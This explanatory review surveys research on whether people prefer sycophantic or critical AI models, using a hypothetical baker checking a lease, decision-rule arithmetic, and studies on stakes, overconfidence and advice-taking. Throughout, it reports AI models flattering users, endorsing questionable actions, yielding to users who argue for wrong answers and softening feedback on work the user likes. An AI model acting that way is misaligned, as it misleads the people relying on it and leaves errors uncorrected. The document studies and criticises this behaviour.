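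Three turns may also be too few, because people may later come to value an objection that first annoyed them, or tire of flattery. The paper's three-week study is relevant here, although the researchers assigned its 1,364 participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, instead of letting them choose. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions, using prompts about questionable plans such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

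The sycophantic version remained appealing throughout the three weeks. Its users consistently felt more understood than the others did, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They felt increasingly understood over time, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral version, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

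About 16% of participants with an AI failed to finish all 12 sessions, with no detectable difference between the three versions. This is one sign that people can tolerate a challenging model, since more would presumably have left that group if they had found the constant questioning unbearable. But participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, whereas the baker would lose no money by closing the app.

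### Choosing, rating and intending to return

Suppose the baker has discussed her lease with both sibling models. Opening one of them for her next question is a choice, marking each answer out of five is a rating, and saying she would use one of them again is a stated intention to return. These measures can easily conflict. She might give the critical model top marks for its warning about the exit clause and say she will come back to it, but open the agreeable one the next evening because she is tired.

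Most of the evidence that people "prefer" sycophantic AI consists of ratings and stated intentions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read one reply that either endorsed or criticized the poster's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past for eight turns, either with a sycophantic model or with one that disapproved of what they had done.

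Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. The 13% is the difference between two average answers on a seven-point scale, not a share of users, and in the live chats it came to about 0.6 points. The number of people who would actually return could differ by much more or much less.

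Live chats with the sycophantic model also left people feeling about 25% more in the right about their conflict than chats with the disapproving model, and about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They liked the sycophantic model, even though it had served them worse if the other side had a point.

Each participant saw only one version, so none of them chose between the two. Stanford (2026) announced that users "still preferred the agreeable AI", and the paper uses similar language. That is reasonable shorthand for higher ratings, but it could suggest that people compared the two models and knowingly chose the agreeable one.

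Comparing models may matter, because people who see only one can have trouble telling that it is biased in their favour. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports three other experiments in which participants considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, where everyone tried all three versions, people gave objectivity as a reason for choosing the challenging one. The questions differed between studies, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, someone who has just read a counterargument from Model B can more easily notice that it was missing from Model A's answer.

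Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a friendly manner explained the ratings. In one experiment, they wrote the replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Whether the reply agreed with the user affected how people rated it and whether they would return, but style had no detectable effect of its own on either.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline without special instructions, an "objective" version instructed to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, and two versions that were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up with the correct answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

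The researchers then assigned 200 people to one of the four versions and had them discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Participants also found the objective version less respectful than any of the others, despite its instructions. Neither sycophantic version did detectably better than the baseline on any of these ratings, although with about 50 people per version the study could have missed a small difference.

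People exchanged about the same number of messages with each version, so lower ratings didn't go with shorter conversations. In a separate study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written. Those using the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with about 9 for those using the baseline, but the final emails were of similar quality.

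It isn't clear what people disliked about the objective version. The instructions changed both the model's style and how often it agreed, and the researchers say they can't separate the two. Cheng and colleagues' result on style suggests that disagreement was at least part of the reason, but their warm and neutral styles don't cover every way an objection can sound disrespectful.

People can also learn from a chatbot that they don't much enjoy. The psychologists Hall and Hart published an experiment on this in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. According to Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), 438 people each picked a relationship issue they cared about and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its default settings. Those with the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed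 the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth.

The longer replies are useful evidence because they are behaviour rather than opinion, though people may write more only because they have to defend themselves. People's sense that they have learned something is weaker evidence that they have. Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Despite the article's title, each participant used only one chatbot, so the experiment shows which chatbot people liked but not which they would choose.

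*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* has some evidence that people's preferences can differ between judging advice and choosing an advisor. Participants first compared advisors after reading their recommended decisions and reasons. Some advisors recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured but gave reasons that didn't fit those values, while others did the reverse. Participants then chose advisors for new tasks, in which the AI would give advice, write a draft or act for them. Their preferences shifted towards advisors that had recommended the decision their values favoured.

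Participants couldn't see how an advisor would handle the new task, so they had to rely on their earlier impressions. They could also decline to use an AI, which may have changed the mix of people who chose an advisor. If people choose between sibling models in the same way, they may appreciate a well-argued objection when they read it, but then pick the model that tends to reach their own conclusion. Critical models would then do better in ratings than in the choices that follow.

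What people think of an advisor may not affect what they do, either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real incentives after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the AI advisors as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also as more sycophantic, so people can evidently notice that an advisor is sycophantic and still trust it more. Yet donations were similar in all three groups.

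### Whether people want even more agreement

If users always preferred more flattery, companies would have a reason to keep adding it. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether users prefer it in the same experiment that showed AI advice narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. Each participant did ten of 30 tasks, such as forecasting a company's earnings, investing money or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. They made each decision either without a chat or after a few minutes with one of two chatbots. The baseline chatbot resembled ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

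To measure whether the advice pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, the economists looked at the gap between two groups. In the $3 task, for example, some people leaned towards sending a substantial amount and others towards sending little or nothing. If a chatbot simply encourages everyone, the generous send more, the others send less, and the gap widens. The economists call this divergence, and they call a narrowing gap convergence. To combine tasks with different units, they divided each decision by the standard deviation among people who made it without a chat. The change in the gap is then

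(effect of the chat on people who leaned up) − (effect of the chat on people who leaned down).

The baseline chatbot lowered the decisions of people who leaned up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people who leaned down by 0.103, narrowing the gap between the groups by 0.216. Without a chat, the groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the baseline chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was almost the same as with no chat.

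Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% expected the baseline chatbot to make the two groups diverge. But only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even weak signs of divergence.

Two groups can converge and both end up wrong. But in tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a baseline chat. That is an average, so the chatbot may still have pushed some people further in the wrong direction.

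After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been. They also said whether they would prefer the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. For a random 1% of participants, one of these answers took effect, which gave people a small reason to answer honestly. The table shows how the results changed when the chatbot was more sycophantic and when it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

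| | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usefulness (1–5)** | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| **Enjoyment (1–5)** | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| **Wanted the same chatbot again** | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

Extra sycophancy made all three results slightly worse. The fall in demand, 15 people in 1,000, is the least certain because it is significant only at the 10% level. It is safer to conclude that participants didn't want the extra flattery than that it drove them away. The model's generation mattered more than its sycophancy, which fits the suspicion that many people who switch models want a better one rather than one that disagrees more.

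The instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%. Participants knew that they might encounter chatbots with different styles, but not what the differences were, so asking for a different chatbot doesn't show that they wanted a more critical one.

More importantly, neither chatbot was more critical than the baseline. The experiment shows what happens when an already sycophantic model becomes more so, but not whether people would have liked a model that gave equal numbers of arguments for and against their leaning, or one that mostly gave arguments against it. Conlon and Schwardmann claim only that people don't seem to want more sycophancy than current models provide, not that they dislike sycophancy as such.

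The economists sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies to find out whether their baseline was typical. Each task had two messages, one leaning each way. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. There has been no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

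The economists conclude that companies could make their models more sycophantic but choose not to. But the audit covers only the first reply to a tidy description of a problem, and Anthropic's figures suggest that models are more sycophantic once a user starts arguing. The model that scored the replies was also retired, so the economists used a different one for models added after April 2026, which makes the lack of a recent trend a little less certain.

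In a smaller test, the economists ran three models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings. The share of supporting arguments changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction, so the baker can't count on a slower model that reasons longer to disagree more.

### What each version was competing against

Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people chose sycophancy, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly disliked additional sycophancy. These results are compatible if ordinary chatbots already provide about as much agreement as people want. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this, writing that existing models may be close to users' "bliss point". If so, a model would lose approval by becoming much more critical than the default but gain little or nothing by becoming more agreeable.

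The other experiments fit this pattern. Three of them allow a comparison with something like an ordinary chatbot in the critical direction, and three in the agreeable direction:

| | More critical than the default | More agreeable than the default |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Lower respect, satisfaction and trust | No detectable difference |
| Hall and Hart, as reported by Lee | Less liking and enjoyment, more engagement | Similar |
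| Cheng and colleagues | Lower quality ratings, trust and intention to return | Not tested |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Not tested | Slightly less useful and enjoyable |

The study by Cheng and colleagues belongs in the table because their sycophantic model endorsed users' actions in the live chats about as often as leading commercial models do. The experiment was therefore closer to a comparison of an ordinary chatbot with a disapproving one than of a flatterer with an honest model. The researchers did not include a neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

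Another possible explanation for the pattern is that the baseline in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* already scored 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, so a more agreeable version had little room to do better. That can't explain Conlon and Schwardmann's results, where the averages were about 3.5. People may also be used to how current chatbots talk and rate anything unfamiliar lower. If so, the amount of agreement they prefer could change with the default, and a company that made its default more critical might lose approval for only a few months.

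The critical versions in these experiments were also quite extreme. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their challenging version to look for flaws, and Cheng and colleagues' critical model disapproved of what the user had done. Real siblings may differ much less, perhaps too little for the baker to develop a preference.

The type of task could also explain some of the difference. Three of the experiments were about personal relationships, where feeling understood is part of what people want from a conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks mostly involved money, and in many of them a good answer earned a bonus. Their participants were more interested in talking to an AI about complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer than about moral ones. A lease is more like a task with a correct answer, since somebody can check its clauses and sums, although the baker's hopes for her shop also make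 it personal.

But task type can't explain everything. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people rated the objective version lower in discussions of plastics and the working week, which aren't intimate subjects. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between moral and other tasks. Their moral tasks were small, though, and sending a stranger part of $3 is very different from deciding whether to apologize to one's sister.

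Incentives also don't seem to be the main reason for the different results. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants gave the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower marks even in the usefulness and enjoyment ratings, which had no effect on what they got. Money may still have mattered less directly, because a chat that helped with the task could be worth up to $3. None of the other experiments gave people a comparable reason to value a correct answer over a pleasant conversation. This comparison doesn't settle whether people with much more to lose would look for criticism.

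None of these experiments told people which model was the critical one. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study saw only the letters A, B and C, and had to try all three models before choosing. In an app, people see a name or a short description and usually choose before trying any of the models. Some people who would dislike a challenging conversation might still pick a model described as giving honest criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites an international survey in which truthfulness was the quality people most often said they wanted from AI.

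A label might also change how people take the criticism. Hedrih reports that people tend to see a disagreeable chatbot as biased. If the baker knows she has picked a model designed to look for problems, she has another explanation for its objections and might be less offended by them. But she might also dismiss them more easily, because she expects it to find something wrong every time. And a label could put off people who would have liked the model if they had tried it.

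No published experiment appears to have let people choose a model labelled as more critical for a decision with real consequences. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* comes close. Its participants selected advisors for particular tasks, but the advisors differed in how well they matched the participants' values, not in how readily they challenged them.

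## Do people turn to the more critical model when more is at stake?

In the experiments so far, a good decision earned participants a few dollars at most, and usually nothing. The baker is about to commit to five years of rent, so we might expect her to want a more critical model to review her lease than to review a new menu. How much she gains from the more critical model also depends on how likely the lease is to have a flaw, which she has to guess when she picks a model.

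### A rule for choosing the critical sibling

Suppose the baker will ask only one of two siblings. Let p be her estimate of the probability that her plan is flawed. Let D be the critical sibling's chance of catching a flaw minus the agreeable sibling's, and let L be the loss she avoids if she hears about the flaw. The expected benefit of choosing the critical sibling over the agreeable one is pDL.

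Criticism also has costs. Hearing it takes time and may spoil her mood, which costs her c whether or not the plan is sound. If the plan is sound, which she thinks has probability 1 − p, the critical sibling is also more likely to raise a false objection. F is that extra rate, and k is what each false objection costs her, for example through a needless delay. Choosing the critical sibling pays when

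pDL > c + (1 − p)Fk,

which is the same as p > (c + Fk) / (DL + Fk).

Suppose D = 0.4, c = $20, F = 0.3 and k = $100. If a flaw would cost her $1,000, the threshold is 50/430, so she should choose the critical sibling if she thinks the chance of a flaw is above 11.6%. If a flaw would cost her $10,000, the threshold falls to 50/4,030, or about 1.2%. Higher stakes should therefore push people towards the critical sibling, even when they think a flaw is unlikely.

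Suppose the true risk is 20% but the tenant believes it is 1%. With $10,000 at stake, she expects the more critical model to save her 0.01 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $40 and cost her about $50, so she declines it. It would actually save her $800 on average and cost her $44, so her overconfidence costs her $756. With $1,000 at stake, the same misjudgment would cost her only $36. She would choose the more critical model if the stakes were above about $12,400, but someone who put the risk at 0.1% would decline it until they reached about $125,000. A more doubtful tenant with the same lease might reread it or call a lawyer. The overconfident tenant is less likely to do either, so she is the one who most needs the model's objection, though she sees the least reason to choose that model.

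The rule assumes that she knows which sibling is critical and roughly how often it is right. It also counts every dollar equally, although a baker who would go bankrupt from a $10,000 loss should choose the critical sibling at an even lower p. Most importantly, it assumes that she acts on valid objections. If she acts on only half of them, the $10,000 threshold doubles to about 2.5%, and if she ignores them all, criticism only takes up her time and worries her.

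Her estimate may also depend on which sibling she talks to first. Suppose she first thinks a flaw is 5% likely, and the agreeable sibling gives her three reassuring examples, each of which she considers twice as likely if the lease is sound as if it has a flaw. Her estimate falls to about 0.7%, and she no longer thinks she has good reason to consult the critical sibling about a $10,000 risk, although she did have good reason before that conversation.

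The calculation also kept the downsides of criticism fixed while the stakes rose, which may be unrealistic. A false objection to a menu wastes an afternoon, but one to a lease could lose her the shop to another tenant. Criticism of a plan she has built her hopes on may also be harder to hear. The table shows how the threshold changes if these downsides grow with the stakes.

| | L | k | c | Threshold for p |
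|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small decision** | $1,000 | $100 | $20 | 11.6% |
| **Only the loss grows** | $10,000 | $100 | $20 | 1.2% |
| **False objections also cost more** | $10,000 | $1,000 | $20 | 7.4% |
| **Criticism is also harder to hear** | $10,000 | $1,000 | $200 | 11.6% |

If all three grow tenfold, the threshold doesn't move. Whether people turn to the more critical model when more is at stake therefore depends on whether high stakes make them judge risks better and whether high stakes make criticism more unpleasant. Experiments can measure both, at least roughly.

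### Do high stakes correct overconfidence?

Overconfidence would be less of a barrier if people estimated risks more accurately when more depended on the answer. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Cognitive Biases*, with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students could earn a bonus of up to $1.30 or up to $130 for solving problems that people often get wrong. The larger bonus was more than a typical participant's monthly income.

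One of the problems calls for an estimate much like the baker's p. About 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result to 9.6% of women without cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has only about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but people usually guess much higher because they neglect how rare the disease is. They are usually too alarmed, whereas the baker is not alarmed enough, but both misjudge a probability.

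Students playing for the larger bonus took about 40% longer than those playing for the smaller one, but the two groups' error rates were statistically indistinguishable in five of the six tasks. Scores improved slightly on the sixth, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Even with more than a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90%, and students were about as confident as those with less to win.

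Enke and colleagues suggest that many students didn't know how to approach the problems, and that extra effort couldn't make up for this. The baker might likewise read her lease three times without noticing that it lacks an exit clause, because she doesn't know that leases can have one. The students had no adviser to consult, so the experiment can't show whether high stakes would have led them to seek one. But since their confidence hardly changed, they probably wouldn't have felt much more need for a critic.

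Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people an AI to consult. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details the AI nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These sums are small, but the basic payment for taking part was only 30 pence.

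People used the AI less when money was at stake. In one experiment, they consulted it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when nothing was at stake. In the next, which reminded them of the payment at every question, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. With money at stake, accuracy rose from 10% to 17% in the first experiment and from 11% to 16% in the second. In the last experiment, the AI's answers appeared automatically, and accuracy still rose from 7% to 14%. This suggests that people with money at stake were more willing to override the AI.

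The AI had a much larger effect on confidence than the money did. In the one experiment that measured it, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100:

| | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI, no money at stake** | 29.6 | 28% |
| **No AI, money at stake** | 37.7 | 33% |
| **AI available, no money at stake** | 75.9 | 10% |
| **AI available, money at stake** | 73.5 | 17% |

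People were badly overconfident when they used the AI, although their confidence roughly matched their accuracy without it. The money barely reduced this overconfidence. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, and incentives didn't eliminate the pattern.

The film questions were designed to catch people out, and people used to chatbots being right had some reason to trust this one. Nobody has tested whether confidence rises as far above accuracy when the AI is usually correct. The experiment also offered only one AI, so the obvious way to be more careful was to rely on it less. If the baker reacts to high stakes the same way, she will close the app and miss the more critical model's objection too.

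### Following advice on serious matters

The largest study of how people act on a chatbot's personal advice is the UK AI Security Institute's *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

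Automated graders rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each suggested action was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a measure of stakes. There was no reliable difference in how often people followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice. They followed advice with high or very high stakes more than 60% of the time. The seriousness of the problem mattered somewhat more. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems and least likely (62%) when they had rated their problem's severity as very high.

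Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users did not adjust their reliance to the stakes, which is a little stronger than their results support. They estimated that users followed advice less when the stakes were higher, and the uncertainty interval only just included zero. Users also followed advice less for the most serious problems, so they may have been modestly more cautious when more was at stake. The researchers could not ethically assign people to serious problems, so those who had them may have differed in other ways. The study also relied on people's own reports of what they had done.

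Following high-stakes advice is also not a mistake if the advice is good. The study filtered out harmful replies, and only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful before filtering. It shows that most people act on a chatbot's advice even when the problem is serious. That makes it more important which sibling model they ask, but everyone in the study talked to the same model, so it doesn't show which one they would have picked.

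Two of its findings bear on whether people heed objections. Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is encouraging because valid objections to a plan are often surprising. But an exploratory analysis linked flattery from the chatbot to a greater tendency to follow its advice, although sycophancy as a whole made no detectable difference. The quality of an AI's reasons seems to matter too. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. So if the baker sees an objection that explains what she would lose without the missing clause, she may well act on it.

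### More advice or more critical advice

People worried about a big decision may ask for more advice without asking for more critical advice. In Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a commercial survey and therefore weak evidence, 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot about something personal, and 18% had acted on its advice without a second opinion. If the 18% are all among the 43%, about two in five of those who asked acted without a second opinion.

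A second opinion from the same model can also add little. In the invented example of 100 leases, the agreeable sibling objected to 6 of the 30 flawed ones, or 20%. If its misses were random, asking it three times would raise the baker's chance of hearing about a flaw to 49%. But if it misses flaws because she keeps writing that she is happy with the plan, it will mostly miss the same ones each time. Asking the critical sibling once would give her an 80% chance.

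Some people consult a model for reassurance. WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* describes David Kendrick, a 53-year-old IT manager in Ohio who often consults ChatGPT. He asked whether to put more of a recent raise towards his debts or into a retirement account, and followed its suggestion. Kendrick sees a human adviser once a year, but he says that having advice at any time, and being reassured that his plans look OK, calms his anxiety about money. For someone like him, losing that calm is part of the cost c, and that part probably grows with the sum involved.

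People generally have a moderate preference for information that agrees with them. *Feeling validated versus being correct* (2009) is a meta-analysis of experiments in which people chose between information that supported their views and information that challenged them. It found a preference of 0.36 standard deviations for supporting information. The size of the preference depended on how strongly people wanted to defend their position and how strongly they wanted to be accurate. High stakes could strengthen both motives. The baker has more reason to get the lease right than to get a menu right, but she has probably also told her family about the shop, which could make her more inclined to defend her plan.

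Dolores Albarracín, one of the psychologists behind the meta-analysis, gave the University of Illinois examples of people putting accuracy first. People who love a house still have it inspected before they buy it, and patients who like their surgeon may still get a second opinion before a major operation. These examples suggest that people seek criticism when a great deal is at stake. But inspections are also a normal part of buying a house, so a buyer doesn't need to suspect a problem to get one, and a low p does less to prevent it. Users have no similar custom of choosing a critical chatbot.

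Caution may even lead some people to choose the more agreeable model. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize with a charity. Those who saw their adviser as more sycophantic also saw it as less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers. Someone who fears being misled about a large sum may therefore take agreement as a sign of good faith. This is speculative, since the study measured only a correlation and didn't vary the size of the prize.

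### Who asks to hear what is wrong

We don't have an experiment that offers people a critical AI for a high-stakes decision. The closest evidence on whether people choose criticism comes from how they deal with teachers, consultants and doctors, and applying it to chatbots involves some guesswork.

In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, Finkelstein and Fishbach (2011) gave people a choice similar to picking from a menu of labelled sibling models. In one study, students listed what they did to help the environment, then learned that a consultant had time to comment on either their effective actions or their ineffective ones. Among regular members of environmental groups, 92% chose to hear about the ineffective actions, compared with 74% of other students.

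Another study tested whether feeling like an expert is enough to make people seek criticism. The researchers asked 73 women how often they had manicures. For one group, the highest answer on the scale was once a week, which made most of them feel like beginners. For the other, it was more than once every two years, which made them feel like regulars. Both groups had similar habits, but all of the "regulars" asked to hear how they could improve their nail care, compared with 74% of the "beginners".

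Finkelstein and Fishbach attribute this to how people use feedback. Novices want to know whether a goal is worth pursuing and whether they can reach it, so praise keeps them going. Experts have already answered both questions and want to know where they are falling short. In the decision rule, feeling experienced lowers c.

It might lower p as well. The consultant was certain to find fault with anyone's nails, so the women, unlike the baker, didn't have to wonder whether there was a fault to find. If the baker had rented four shops before, criticism of her fifth lease might hurt her less, but she might also be more confident that the lease was fine, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

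She is an expert on bread but a novice on leases. This evidence suggests she would be more open to criticism of her recipes than of her lease, even though a mistake in a recipe would only waste a batch of dough and the lease could ruin her.

Even so, about three quarters of the novices chose criticism, while at most a quarter of participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues picked the challenging version. But the consultant's criticism had a clear label, promised ways to improve and came as a single comment, whereas the challenging chatbot had no label and questioned people about their personal lives for three turns. People may dislike arguing with a chatbot more than they dislike learning about a mistake.

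Neither nail care nor recycling involves high stakes. Fishbach told Marketplace (2013), an American business programme, that as people become more committed to a goal, negative feedback becomes more important relative to praise. That would favour the more critical model for important decisions, but being committed to a goal is different from having a lot to lose. The baker may be so committed to having her own shop that she welcomes any advice about running it, but not advice against renting the one she has in mind.

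Criticism may also discourage novices who do receive it. In the environmental study, the researchers later gave students positive or negative feedback at random and asked how much of a possible $25 prize they would give to Greenpeace. Novices pledged an average of $8.31 after praise but only $1.24 after criticism, while experts pledged $2.92 after praise and $8.53 after criticism. A first-time tenant who reads that her lease has no exit clause might therefore give up on the shop when she only needed to ask the landlord to add one.

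### When the news could be very bad

Some people refuse information because they dread what they might learn. Ganguly and Tasoff tested this with 194 sexually active young adults, as Claremont Graduate University (2014) reported. They drew participants' blood, taught them about two types of herpes virus, and let them decide whether to have the sample tested. According to WGBH's *Why we think ignorance is bliss, even when it hurts our health* (2014), the researchers tried to remove every other reason for declining and used graphic pictures to show which type was worse.

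Participants who refused a test gave up $10. Nearly 7% refused the test for the milder type, and nearly 12% refused the test for the more severe type. For those people, the dread of a bad result outweighed both the money and the value of knowing. The higher refusal rate for the more severe type reflects the kind of increase in c that could cancel the effect of higher stakes. But about 88% still accepted that test, so the increase didn't cancel the effect for most people.

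Avoidance is more common in ordinary medical care. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined results covering more than half a million people in 25 countries and found that about 30% avoided medical information or were likely to. Estimated rates were highest for Alzheimer's (41%) and Huntington's (40%), followed by HIV (32%), cancer (29%) and diabetes (24%).

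The two diseases at the top of the list are incurable, which may explain their high avoidance rates better than the stakes do. L is only the loss that a person can avert, so it can be small for a devastating disease that nobody can treat. Cancer can kill, but doctors can often treat it, and its avoidance rate is close to that for diabetes. The comparison is rough because different studies covered different diseases. The Alzheimer's estimate also rests on three studies, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 81%.

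People's sense of control also predicted avoidance. They avoided information more if they felt less able to manage their health (avoidance had a correlation of −0.28 with confidence in managing it), felt overwhelmed by information (0.26) or distrusted the medical system (−0.25 with trust). If the same is true of leases, timing will matter a great deal. The baker can use criticism on Thursday, when she can still ask for an exit clause, but by Saturday she has signed and it can do little except upset her. People may be most willing to consult the more critical model before they commit themselves, and least willing once they feel trapped.

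### Those who must justify a decision and those with no one to ask

Suppose a property manager signs leases for a chain of bakeries. If one goes wrong, she has to explain it to her employer, so a flaw would damage her reputation as well as lose the company money. She has also seen enough leases to know that flaws are common, so she probably won't put p as low as 1%. Both are reasons to expect her to choose the critical sibling more readily than the baker would.

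Experiments on accountability support part of this. Students in Skitka's flight simulator tended to make more errors if they felt the aid relieved them of responsibility. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later tested accountability directly. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, that study, published in 2000, showed that holding people accountable for accuracy reduces overreliance on automated aids, including errors made by accepting a recommendation despite evidence against it. Marcoccia and colleagues see a parallel in their own results, since paying people for accuracy also made them override the AI more often. But they did not record whether participants checked the AI's answers elsewhere, and they say it is unknown whether reputational stakes would have a larger effect than their small payments.

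This research concerns how carefully people check the aid they have, not which aid they choose, so it only weakly supports the inference that people who check more would also pick a model that objects more. What the property manager has to justify probably matters too. A critical model helps her if her employer judges her on the quality of her leases. But if her employer judges her on how fast she opens shops, or already favours the site, she may prefer a reply she can file as proof that she checked, which the more agreeable model is more likely to provide.

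The baker may have more to gain from the critical sibling, despite answering to nobody, because no one else is likely to catch the flaw. Suppose a lawyer would find 90% of the extra flaws that the critical sibling catches. For a tenant with a lawyer, D then falls from 0.4 to 0.04, and the threshold for a $10,000 loss rises from 1.2% to 11.6%. Someone who can't afford a lawyer should therefore choose the critical sibling even when a flaw seems much less likely.

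Many people may be in that position. Some users who brought Anthropic's chatbot high-stakes questions, such as those about medication doses and immigration, said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of people seeking personal guidance mentioned having sought support from friends, family, professionals or other digital sources, although others may have done so without mentioning it. Whether people without a professional choose more critical models is unknown. The medical research gives some reason to doubt that they do, because people who feel overwhelmed or unable to cope are more likely to avoid bad news, and having nobody to help could make both feelings worse.

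Asking another person doesn't guarantee criticism either. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed the participant's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisers, who were other participants. Only 3% of the human advisers openly challenged the plan, and none of the AI advisers did.

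## Do people who get a more critical model make fewer errors?

Suppose the baker does ask the critical sibling about her lease. The model can only help if it notices that the exit clause is missing and objects. She then has to believe the objection and change the right thing, which here means asking the landlord for a way to leave early, not haggling over the rent. The chance that she corrects a flawed plan is the product of four chances:

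The probability that a user's error gets corrected is the product of four probabilities: that the model detects the error, that it points it out if it detected it, that the user believes the objection if the model raised one, and that she makes the right change if she believed it.

In the invented example of 100 leases, 30 had a serious flaw. The critical sibling objected to 24 of those, and the agreeable sibling to 6. If tenants believe two thirds of valid objections, and three quarters of those who believe one make the right change, then half of the objections lead to a better lease. The critical sibling therefore saves 12 tenants from a flawed lease and the agreeable one saves 3, so the difference between them falls from 18 leases to 9. Even with the critical sibling, 18 of the 30 tenants still sign a flawed lease.

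### Where the chain breaks

Telling a model to be more critical doesn't add to its knowledge of a subject such as leases. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested the knowledge of its four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with questions that contained no user opinions. All four answered between 53% and 55% correctly, although they differed greatly in how well they held their position when a user kept arguing. Versions that differ only in their instructions will therefore tend to overlook the same flaws.

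A model may also fail to object clearly enough to change anyone's mind. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) observed novices using ChatGPT to debug machine-learning code. ChatGPT didn't flatter them outlandishly, but it didn't firmly correct their faulty ideas either, and it did little to improve their understanding. Even a model instructed to judge on the merits can give softer feedback when it knows the user likes the work. In the *Accuracy-Approval Gap* tests, when a user said they really liked a piece of work, the objective version's feedback became more positive in 65% of the cases where it changed at all, compared with 95% for the baseline. A model that ignored the user's opinion would be at about 50%.

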